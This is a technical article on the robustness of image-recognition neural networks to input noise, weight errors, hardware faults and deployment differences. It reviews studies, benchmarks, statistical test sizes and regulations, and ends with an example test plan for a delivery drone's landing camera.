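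Their analysis of a simple linear classifier suggests why robustness carries over only to a limited extent. One of the classifier's inputs is fairly reliable and hard to reverse, while the others carry a weak signal of average size η. The classifier becomes more robust as the weight of the reliable input grows relative to the others. Adversarial training with input changes of size ε multiplies this relative weight by η/(η − ε), while SAM with weight changes of size ε multiplies it by roughly 1 + (2/3)·ε². For η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by 0.17%. To match adversarial training, SAM would need weight changes of about 1.2, which is too large for the approximation to be reliable.

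### Same answers, different weights

Robustness to input errors depends only on the function a network computes, while robustness to weight errors also depends on how the weights produce that function. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly in how robust they are to weight errors.

A network can become much less robust to weight errors without becoming less robust to input noise. Suppose the example network gains two identical neurons, h3 = h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2), with output weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions always cancel, so the enlarged network gives the same scores as the original, and tests that vary only the inputs cannot distinguish the two. Input noise with σ = 0.1 changes the answer at (2, 1) in 1.7% of cases for both. But with independent 10% errors in the output weights, the original network gives the wrong answer in 0.3% of cases and the enlarged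 one in 41%.

A common way to summarise sensitivity to weights is flatness. A network is in a flat region if small weight changes hardly affect its loss. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, argue that flatness protects against input changes only near the input where one measures it. Their measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, contains the factor

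Σ_j p_j·(1 − p_j)

where p_j is the probability that the network assigns to class j. With two classes, this factor is 0.5 for a network that is undecided and 0.02 for one that is 99% sure. A confident network therefore tends to look flat whether it is right or wrong. Walter and colleagues found that successful attacks often move an image into a large flat region where the network is confidently wrong.

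Even the local guarantee needs correction. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) points out that the published certificate omits the slope of the loss at the individual input. Training can bring the average slope over a dataset to zero while the slopes for single examples remain nonzero. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples all have input 1, but two are in class 1 and one is in class 0. The best possible model assigns class 1 a probability of 2/3. If the input falls to 0.99, the loss for a class-1 example rises by 0.00232, more than 210 times the increase the certificate allows.

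Opazo's corrected bound adds the missing slope. It applies to changes in the values of the last hidden layer, so using it for input changes also requires a limit on how much the earlier layers amplify those changes. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the bound was typically 4% above the actual loss increase when the last hidden layer's values changed by 0.001%, but 38 times too high when they changed by 1%.

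### Adversarial training and damaged weights

Training a network against input attacks can make it more sensitive to changes in its weights. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, using MNIST digits and fully connected networks with four layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons. They trained some networks normally, some against input attacks, some mainly against weight changes and some against both. They then ran a 100-step search for the most harmful combination of small changes to the pixels and the weights.

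A network can learn to tolerate changes to both its inputs and its weights, but it needs training for both. The adversarially trained network tolerated weight changes less well than the ordinary one. Training against weight changes barely improved tolerance of input changes, although the training objective also included a term for small input changes. Adversarial training worked better with an added penalty for sensitivity to weights. The penalty raised the area under the accuracy curve, taken over many strengths of both disturbances, by about 24%.

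These weight changes were deliberate and worst-case, unlike most hardware faults. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) tested random faults instead. They used an MNIST network with three convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 64 filters, and permanently set from 10% to 80% of its weights, chosen at random, to zero. The adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary ones, and the gap became clear above a 20% fault rate.

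They also pruned the adversarially trained networks by removing the smallest weights, then retrained what was left. Removing up to 80% of the weights this way left clean accuracy at 98.3%. Setting 80% of the weights to zero at random, without retraining, reduced it to about 12%, close to guessing. The number of missing weights is therefore a poor measure of damage, because the effect also depends on which weights are missing and whether the network is retrained.

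Pruning had no consistent effect on fault tolerance. With 40% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, average accuracy was 70% without pruning, 94% after pruning 40% of the weights and 72% after pruning 80%. But the five runs without pruning had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the standard error of their average is about 14 points. The difference between 70% and 94% could therefore be due to chance.

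These two studies make it unsafe to assume that adversarial training helps against hardware faults, but they don't show that it usually makes networks more vulnerable to them. MNIST is an easy task, and 20% dead weights is a very high fault rate. In the study by Dangarikar and Merkel, the adversarially trained networks also received five extra rounds of training, so training on attacks may not explain the whole difference. A three-layer network without skip connections or normalisation may also fail differently from a modern image classifier. Neither study tested bit flips.

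*Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 9 to about 17 percentage points, and treats this as a sign of lower fault tolerance. This evidence is indirect and weak, because a network can overfit without being sensitive to faults.

Larger studies rarely test both kinds of disturbance. Jacobson and colleagues note that many researchers have studied corrupted inputs but few have studied random noise in the weights. Trinh and colleagues used ImageNet, but their benchmarks disturb only the inputs. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) has a more suitable design because it measures the loss under small random weight changes, the error on corrupted images and the resistance to attacks, on datasets up to the size of ImageNet.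 To answer the question for hardware, such a study would also need to test stuck weights and bit flips, which small random changes don't represent.

### Why disturbances combine

Even if a network tolerates each disturbance separately, it may not tolerate them together, because they use up the same margin. At (2, 1), input noise with σ = 0.1 gives the example network's score a standard deviation of 0.236, and independent 10% errors in the output weights give it one of 0.180. Because the two errors are independent, together they give

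√(0.236² + 0.180²) = 0.297

The next table shows how often the answer changes.

| Disturbance | Standard deviation of the score | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 0.236 | 1.7% |
| Output-weight noise | 0.180 | 0.3% |
| Both | 0.297 | 4.6% |

The two separate failure rates add up to only 2.0%. The combined rate is higher because the chance of crossing the threshold grows much faster than the standard deviation when failures are rare. For two equal, independent disturbances that each cause one failure in a million, the combined rate is about 390 in a million. When failures are common, the combined rate is lower than the sum. Two such disturbances that each change 30% of the answers change 36% together, which is less than the sum of 60%.

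Systematic errors can combine in the same way. If x1 reads 0.3 too low, the score at (2, 1) falls to 0.125. If the output weight drifts from 1.5 to 1.3, the score falls to 0.3. With either error alone, the network still classifies the input as A, but with both, the score is −0.015 and it classifies the input as B. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so the combined effect depends on their signs.

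Dangarikar and Merkel's averages for their adversarially trained networks also show this pattern. The next table gives how much accuracy the networks lose, in percentage points, when 40% of the remaining weights are stuck at zero, when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and when both happen.

| Weights pruned | Attack alone | Faults alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
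| 0% | 7.2 | 27.9 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 17.5 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| 40% | 7.1 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| 60% | 6.1 | 9.3 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 26.0 | 34.7 | 43.5 |

The combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 3 to 9 points at all five pruning levels, but the runs vary too much to establish the size of this excess.

Noise can also make an attack fail. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) tested three input attacks on a real analog chip and examined whether noise in the weights and outputs protects against them. In the example network, an attack of length 0.25 in the worst direction moves the input (2, 1) just across the boundary. With 10% read noise in the output weights, the answer returns to A in 27% of readings. An attack of length 0.4 succeeds almost every time even with the noise, so the noise protects only against attacks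 that would otherwise barely succeed.

### What the bounds guarantee

A proof can cover all weight changes up to a given size, just as a certificate can cover a range of input changes. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound how far the margin can shrink when every weight in one hidden layer changes by up to ε:

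loss of margin ≤ ε · S · R · R · … · D

S is the sum of the absolute values entering the layer. Each later hidden layer has a factor R, the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any of its neurons. D is the sum of the absolute differences between the output weights of the two classes. If this product is smaller than the margin, the answer can't change.

For the first layer of the example network at (2, 1), S is 2 + 1 = 3 and D is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the margin shrinks by at most 6·ε. The answer stays the same as long as every first-layer weight changes by less than 0.083. This limit is exact, because lowering both weights of the first neuron by 0.083 and raising both weights of the second by the same amount brings the score to zero.

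*Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness* extends the bound to weights and inputs that change together. If each first-layer weight changes by up to ε_w and each reading by up to ε_x, the example network's margin shrinks by at most

6·ε_w + 4·ε_x + 4·ε_w·ε_x

The last term arises because a wrong weight multiplies a wrong reading. With changes of up to 0.05, the bound is 0.30 for the weights alone and 0.20 for the readings alone, so each passes. For the two together it is 0.51, which exceeds the margin of 0.5, so the proof fails. The true worst case still leaves a margin of 0.04, so the bound is only slightly too large here.

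This bound is far too pessimistic for deep networks. If R is 5 in every layer, adding ten hidden layers multiplies the bound by about 10 million and shrinks the weight change it can certify by the same factor. Real errors usually grow much less than the bound, as they do with dead neurons. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the error term grows so quickly through the layers that only small weight changes are practical in training.

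The bounds suggest that penalizing large weights could protect against both disturbances. The weight and input terms contain the same factors for the later layers, so the penalty reduces both terms. This helps only if the network keeps its margin, since halving the example network's output weights halves both the bound and the margin. In a test with a four-layer MNIST network, training with such penalties about doubled the area under the accuracy curve for attacks on the weights.

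Tsai and colleagues also bound the error on new data when the weights change. This bound contains the same products of weights across layers. They call it non-vacuous because it fell as the training set grew when they used their training method. But a falling bound can still be above 100%, in which case it places no useful limit on the error.

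## Designing tests that expose the weaknesses

Proofs of robustness for large networks usually guarantee too little or take too long to compute, so engineers rely mostly on tests. A test can miss a weakness if it applies the wrong disturbance or one that is too mild, if the final score doesn't reflect the failure, or if the tested software differs from the software in use.

### Severity levels are not comparable

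The five severity levels in ImageNet-C and many later benchmarks correspond to software settings, such as the width of a blur, so level 3 of one corruption may be much stronger than level 3 of another. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of these levels on photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, by comparing each corrupted photograph with its original in three ways.

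The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the error in the pixels:

PSNR = 20·log10(1/r)

where r is the root-mean-square error as a share of the pixel range. An error of 10% gives 20 decibels (dB), and halving the error adds 6 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions. LPIPS compares the intermediate values that a trained network computes for the two pictures, and it is 0 if they are identical.

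At level 3, the PSNR is 26.7 dB for JPEG compression (a pixel error of about 5%), 15.8 dB for Gaussian noise (about 16%) and 12.3 dB for fog (about 24%). But by LPIPS, the noise (0.51) changes the picture more than the fog (0.31). Fog shifts the brightness of large areas, which causes large pixel errors but leaves many outlines visible.

To get corruptions of similar strength, a tester can choose levels by their measured values. The next table lists levels with an LPIPS close to 0.3. The last row uses the software from ARNIQA, a method for rating image quality.

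| Corruption | Level | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 0.33 | 22.3 dB |
| Gaussian blur | 2 | 0.32 | 24.3 dB |
| Fog | 3 | 0.31 | 12.3 dB |
| Pixelation | 4 | 0.30 | 24.1 dB |
| Gaussian blur (ARNIQA) | 4 | 0.30 | 24.2 dB |

The two blurs have the same name but different scales. ARNIQA's level 1 leaves the photograph unchanged, and its level 3 is about as strong as ImageNet-C's level 1 by both PSNR and LPIPS. The SSIM values do not fit this pattern, but they may not be comparable, because in the ImageNet-C results even noise with a pixel error of 29% lowers SSIM by only 0.067, which is implausibly little.

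A higher severity level can also distort an image less. Elastic stretching has a PSNR of 12.8 dB at level 2 and 18.7 dB at level 3, and a higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original. The stretching also moves objects without updating their labeled positions, so a detector can lose points for locating an object correctly.

The measurements can also reveal faulty test software. Four of ARNIQA's 24 functions, including one for colour shifts, left the photographs unchanged at all five levels by every measure, so any network would pass those tests. At level 5, the JPEG function's output had a PSNR of 0.5 dB, a pixel error of about 95%. This is far too large for compression and looks like a programming error. Testers should therefore measure the disturbed images before judging a network.

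Two inputs with equal distortion aren't necessarily equally difficult for a network, and Becker and colleagues present their measurements as descriptions rather than predictions. Physical units are more useful for weather and motion. A visibility of 500 metres or an exposure of 1/100 second has a meaning outside the software, and an operator can check it before a flight.

### Sorting disturbances by cause and effect

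Becker and colleagues also classify each disturbance by where it arises and how it changes the image. Their list of causes builds on the recording stages of Drenkow and colleagues and adds data transfer through the system. They distinguish eleven effects, including noise, blur, obstruction and changes over time. The most common combinations form twelve groups.

Tests need to distinguish between disturbances that look alike, because a network that tolerates one may fail on another. For example, poor focus blurs objects according to their distance, motion blurs them along the direction of movement, and excessive smoothing in the camera's software often blurs the whole picture evenly.

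The classification also shows what a benchmark leaves out. All 19 corruptions in the ImageNet-C family come from the environment, the sensor or the image processing, so none represents a loose cable or a memory error in the camera system. Tests on single images also miss problems that appear only over time, such as flicker and repeated frames.

To compare families of image disturbances, Becker and colleagues built COCO-Degradation, which applies 59 disturbances at five levels to 5,000 photographs. They tested four object detectors on it. At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally did more harm than those from ARNIQA. Because the levels differ in strength between the two families, this result doesn't show which is harder at equal distortion. Simulated camera and system faults sometimes caused abrupt failures, which the usual corruptions represent poorly.

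### Which score to report

A network that is 90% accurate in 74 of 75 test conditions and always wrong in the last has a mean accuracy of 88.8%, only 1.2 points below that of a network that is 90% accurate in all 75. If the last condition is fog at the airport where the network will be used, the mean is useless for judging how well the network will work there in fog.

The mean score is the right one to report if the conditions occur about as often in the test as in use, or if the tester weights them to match, because it then estimates how often the network will be right. For a safety requirement, the tester should report the score under the worst condition within the permitted operating range. Without such a range, anyone can lower the worst score by adding a harsher condition.

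The condition with the worst score also needs a second test, on new images, to show whether the weakness is real. If a network's true accuracy is 90% in all 75 conditions and each condition has its own 100 images, the lowest score will typically be about 82% by chance alone.

A curve of accuracy against severity shows where performance collapses. A network that scores 90% at the first four severity levels and 40% at the fifth has the same mean accuracy as one that scores 80% at all five, but its operator needs to know about the drop. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) reports that false colours and phase scrambling, which jumbles the spatial pattern of an image, both reduced a segmentation model's average overlap score from 0.66 to 0.50. Between the mildest and strongest levels, the score fell from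 0.58 to 0.34 with false colours and from 0.66 (no loss) to 0.23 with phase scrambling.

The drop from clean accuracy helps an engineer find which disturbance reduces accuracy, but like rPC and the relative mCE, it can give a better score to the less accurate network.

*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) measured how strong simulated weather must be before a detector fails. The study increased the weather's strength in steps of 2.5% on 100 images and recorded when the detector's output first differed from its output on the original image. Faster R-CNN, one of the four detectors tested, first failed at an average fog strength of 70%. The paper suggests that relying on the detector becomes dangerous above that value.

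That limit is much too high, because an average first failure at 70% means that many images fail earlier. The standard deviation was 18 percentage points, so if the failure points follow a normal distribution, 5% of images fail at a strength of 40% or less and 1% at 27% or less. Pettersen and Zhu add that a safe limit may need to account for the standard deviation, but a test with only 100 images gives little information about the earliest failures, which matter most.

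They also tested every step in order instead of jumping to the middle of the range, because a network may fail in light fog, recover in thicker fog and fail again. In simulated snow, every detector's confidence fell sharply between 0% and 2.5% snow and then rose gradually. Because all the models showed this pattern, they suspect the snow software caused it.

### Searching for harmful combinations

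Testing one disturbance at a time misses failures that occur only when two combine, such as those in the previous section. The example network's input (2, 1) becomes (1, 0.7) if the light halves and the second sensor then reads 0.2 too high. The score is then −0.15, so the network chooses B.

The order in which a test applies disturbances can change its result. If the test software adds the offset first and then halves the readings, the input is (1, 0.6) and the score is 0.05, so the network passes. In reality, the light changes before it reaches the sensor, so the halving should come before the offset. Tests should apply disturbances in their physical order, and Becker and colleagues recommend always reporting that order.

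Four disturbances with six levels each, including "off", give 6^4 = 1,296 settings, of which only 20 have exactly one disturbance switched on. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches this space for settings that reduce accuracy a lot but change the input little. A setting is worth keeping if no other setting is at least as good on both counts and better on one. These settings form the Pareto front.

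Their method, TESTNAV, uses an evolutionary search:

1. Test 110 random settings.
2. Create new settings by mixing the levels of earlier ones and changing some at random.
3. Test the new settings, rank them together with the old ones, and keep the best 110. Among equally ranked settings, prefer those unlike the others, so that the search covers the whole front.
4. Repeat until the test budget runs out.

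To check the search, Arif and colleagues also tested all 1,296 settings. For an image classifier, the disturbances were speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation. When they measured similarity with SSIM, 18 of the 27 settings on the front combined at least two disturbances, and with KID, 23 of 27 did. Testing one disturbance at a time would have missed all of these combinations.

Single disturbances are still the best place to start. Measured by SSIM, 9 of the 20 single disturbances were on the front, compared with only 18 of the 1,275 combinations. A tester can run the 20 single disturbances first, then use the remaining budget for combinations.

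The search reduced testing modestly, as TESTNAV had to test between 36% and 89% of all settings before it found the complete front. Arif and colleagues scored each method by the share of the front it had found, averaged over the search. Random testing scores about 0.5 on this measure. On images with SSIM, TESTNAV scored 0.70 and a greedy search, which always moves to the best neighbouring setting, scored 0.56. But on pairs of questions with one of the text measures, the greedy search scored 0.78 and TESTNAV 0.65. TESTNAV was best in only three of eight comparisons, although its own settings had been tuned on the same data.

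The objective is also limited because similarity to the original image is a poor measure of how likely a condition is in use. A photograph taken in thick fog looks very different from the clear original, yet thick fog may be common on the route. The software also adds noise before blur, whereas in a camera the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise. In the software, the blur smooths the noise, so these combinations may be milder than real ones.

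### How many tests rule out a rare failure

A search can find failures, but it can't show how often they occur. For that, a tester needs random samples from the conditions of use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, a network's failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million tests in total.

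To be likely to pass such a test, a network must be much better than the limit. A network that fails once in a million cases has only a 5% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, a network must fail no more than about once in 28 million cases.

A count of video frames overstates the number of separate tests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a network that misses a pedestrian in one will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures three million frames in 28 hours, but if the scene changes enough every ten seconds to count as a new test, three million tests take about 8,300 hours.

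A random sample also contains few rare conditions. If 1% of flights meet fog, 3,000 random tests include about 30 in fog. If none fail, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but the rate in fog could still be almost 10%. Engineers can estimate the rate in fog more precisely by testing a separate sample of foggy cases. After fixing a failure, they need new test cases, because passing the old ones doesn't show that similar failures are gone.

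### From the trained model to the deployed system

Engineers often train a network in one software system and run it in another. *SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of such differences. Programs decode JPEG files slightly differently and use different methods to shrink images. To halve a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, one method may keep every second pixel and return 0, 0, while another averages neighbours and returns 0.5, 0.5.

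The table gives the losses for two networks in percentage points. The detection score is mean average precision, which is higher when a network classifies and locates objects correctly.

| Difference from training | ResNet-50, classification (76.4%) | Faster R-CNN, detection (37.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG decoder | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Resizing, average over methods | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Resizing, worst method | 1.7 | 3.2 |
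| Colour format | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Handling of image edges in pooling layers | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Enlarging intermediate values | – | 1.7 |
| Calculation of object boxes | – | 2.4 |
| All together | 4.0 | 10.7 |

The combined losses were close to the sums of the worst single losses. The detector lost more than a quarter of its score without any noise, fog or hardware fault. The smallest classifier, designed for a microcontroller, lost up to 9.3 points from resizing alone. The language model test varied only the number format, and the losses were under half a point.

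Common methods for improving robustness did not reliably help in *SysNoise*. Adversarial training made the accuracy losses from decoding and resizing worse, and TENT, which adapts the network during use, raised ResNet-50's average loss from a changed decoder from 1.0 to 4.8 points. Varying the resizing method during training worked better. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with one method ranged from 72.1% to 76.6% across six methods, while that of one trained with a mixture ranged from 75.8% to 76.4%. The mixture included the methods used in the test, so a new method could still cause a larger loss. Using the same image processing in training and on the device is simpler where the hardware allows it.

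Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2022) reported that converting an image classifier between software frameworks changed up to 37% of its labels. Counting changed labels is a stricter check than comparing accuracy. If a conversion makes 5% of the labels wrong and corrects another 5%, accuracy stays the same even though the labels have changed.

These figures come from older models and software, so they are not estimates of the losses in a current system. An engineer can measure those losses directly by running the same stored files through both versions and comparing the values after each step. The search for the cause can start at the first step where the values differ.

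### Testing in a closed loop

When a network steers a vehicle, its output changes what the camera sees next. Errors can build up or be corrected, and a test on stored images can't show which will happen. Suppose a vehicle moves at 10 metres per second and its network steers using 20 images a second. If the heading is always 1° off, the vehicle drifts 1.7 metres sideways in ten seconds. If the heading error varies randomly from image to image, with a standard deviation of 1°, the drift is typically 0.12 metres. Both figures leave out any correction the network may make when it sees the drift.

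Lambertenghi and colleagues disturbed the camera images of a simulated car while the DAVE-2 network controlled its steering and speed. They used the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators, with ten roads and five strengths for each disturbance. They also tested SegFormer, which labels every pixel of a street scene, on stored images. The table gives SegFormer's average overlap score and the share of drives that DAVE-2 completed.

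| Disturbance | SegFormer, stored images | DAVE-2, Udacity | DAVE-2, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |

Impulse noise greatly reduced the score on stored images but hardly affected the drives. The two tests used different networks for different tasks, so this difference doesn't prove that testing on stored images gives wrong results. To separate the effects, one would have to test DAVE-2 on stored images as well.

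Results often differed between the two simulators. Snow stopped most drives in Udacity and almost none in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference to physics, since Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car moves the car more directly. The networks were also trained separately for each simulator, on different images, so physics may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a good result in one simulator is weak evidence that a network will drive well on a real road.

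Completion rates also hide poor driving. With Gaussian noise in Udacity, the car completed 86% of the drives, but a measure of its sideways unsteadiness rose from 2.8% to 44.8%. With stronger colours in Donkey Car, the car never left the road but ran out of time in 27 of 50 drives. The test software can cause failures too. Lambertenghi and colleagues left out zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per image, nearly three times the simulator's limit.

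### What official rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and a separate paragraph covers attacks. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions, but it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or a test that systems must pass.

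An amendment has postponed these duties. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 15 does not apply directly to drones under EU aviation law, but aviation regulators have to take its requirements into account when they write their own rules.

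Parts 1 and 2 of the international standard ISO/IEC 24029 describe methods for assessing a neural network's robustness, but don't specify how robust a network must be. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, the kind used to produce certificates.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance rather than law, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the operating conditions, collect data that cover them, and test the trained model under normal and adverse conditions. It then asks them to check that converting the model to its final form has not changed its properties, and to test it again in that form.

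| Text | Bad sensor data | Semantic changes | Hardware faults | Deployment differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Test and proof methods | Test and proof methods | Not its main subject | Not its main subject |
| EASA concept paper | Within the operating conditions | Within the operating conditions | Mostly left to other aviation rules | Explicitly |

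Meeting any of these texts still leaves the developer to choose the disturbances, their strengths and the acceptable failure rate.

### A test plan for a drone camera

Suppose a delivery drone lands by itself. A network processes images from a downward-facing camera, and the drone climbs away if the network detects a person in the landing area. The drone may fly in daylight, at dusk, in low sun, in light rain and in fog with at least 500 metres of visibility. The developers require that it go ahead with the landing in at most 1% of approaches to an occupied area. A fence and a warning sound provide further protection.

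| Step | What the developers test | Amount | What stops the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software | The same files in the training software and on the drone | 5,000 images | An unexplained difference |
| 2. Single disturbances | Ten disturbances at five strengths | 2,000 images for each of 50 conditions | Too many missed people within the permitted range |
| 3. Combinations | The four most harmful disturbances at six levels each | 500 images for each of 1,296 settings | The same |
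| 4. Faults | Random bit flips, frozen images, missing images | 9,604 bit flips, and each camera fault at every stage of landing | A landing without a valid image |
| 5. Simulation | Complete landings under the worst combinations | 200 settings with 20 landings each | A landing on a person |
| 6. Flights | Approaches to a dummy in five conditions | 459 in each condition | One wrong decision to land |

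The strengths in step 2 are based on the drone's operating conditions. If it moves sideways at 5 metres per second and the exposure lasts 1/100 second, the ground moves 5 centimetres during the exposure. At a height where one pixel covers 1 centimetre, this causes 5 pixels of blur. At dusk, the camera may need 1/25 second, which increases the blur to 20 pixels. A person seen from above is only about 50 pixels wide, so step 3 should combine darkness and motion blur. The developers also test strengths beyond the permitted range to see how close that range is to a sudden collapse in performance.

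Step 2 includes semantic changes. A person seen from above can face any direction, so the test rotates each image through 360 degrees. It also includes people who are sitting, lying down or wearing clothes the colour of the ground. The area remains unsafe to land in under all of these changes.

If the drone's computer processes 30 images a second, step 3 takes six hours, so no search algorithm is necessary. Simulated landings are slower, at one minute each. Running 20 landings at each of the 1,296 settings would take 18 days, so step 5 uses a search limited to 200 settings, which takes just under three days.

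A frozen image is especially dangerous because it can show an empty area long after someone has walked into it. The network classifies the frozen image correctly, so tests on individual images cannot find the problem. The developers freeze the camera feed during simulated landings and check that the drone detects the freeze and climbs away. They also have the drone classify a few stored images before each descent to catch lasting memory errors.

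During the flights, a software limit stops every descent five metres above the dummy. Each approach counts as one test, however many images it contains, and the developers vary the site, the clothing and the dummy's position between approaches. For one condition, 299 approaches without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To have 95% confidence in all five results together, the developers need 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 error-free approaches per condition, or 2,295 in total.

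This rule is so strict that a drone that wrongly decides to land in only 0.1% of approaches, a tenth of the allowed rate, would fail in at least one condition about 90% of the time. If the developers allow up to two errors per condition, such a drone would pass 76% of the time, but they need about 840 approaches in each condition. They have to choose the rule before the first flight, because changing it after an error would make the stated confidence wrong.

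If the drone fails only in fog, the operator can approve it for the other four conditions. The developers can use the fog recordings to improve the network, but they then have to test the new version on a new set of approaches in fog. They also have to repeat the earlier steps, because retraining may have changed the drone's behaviour in clear weather.
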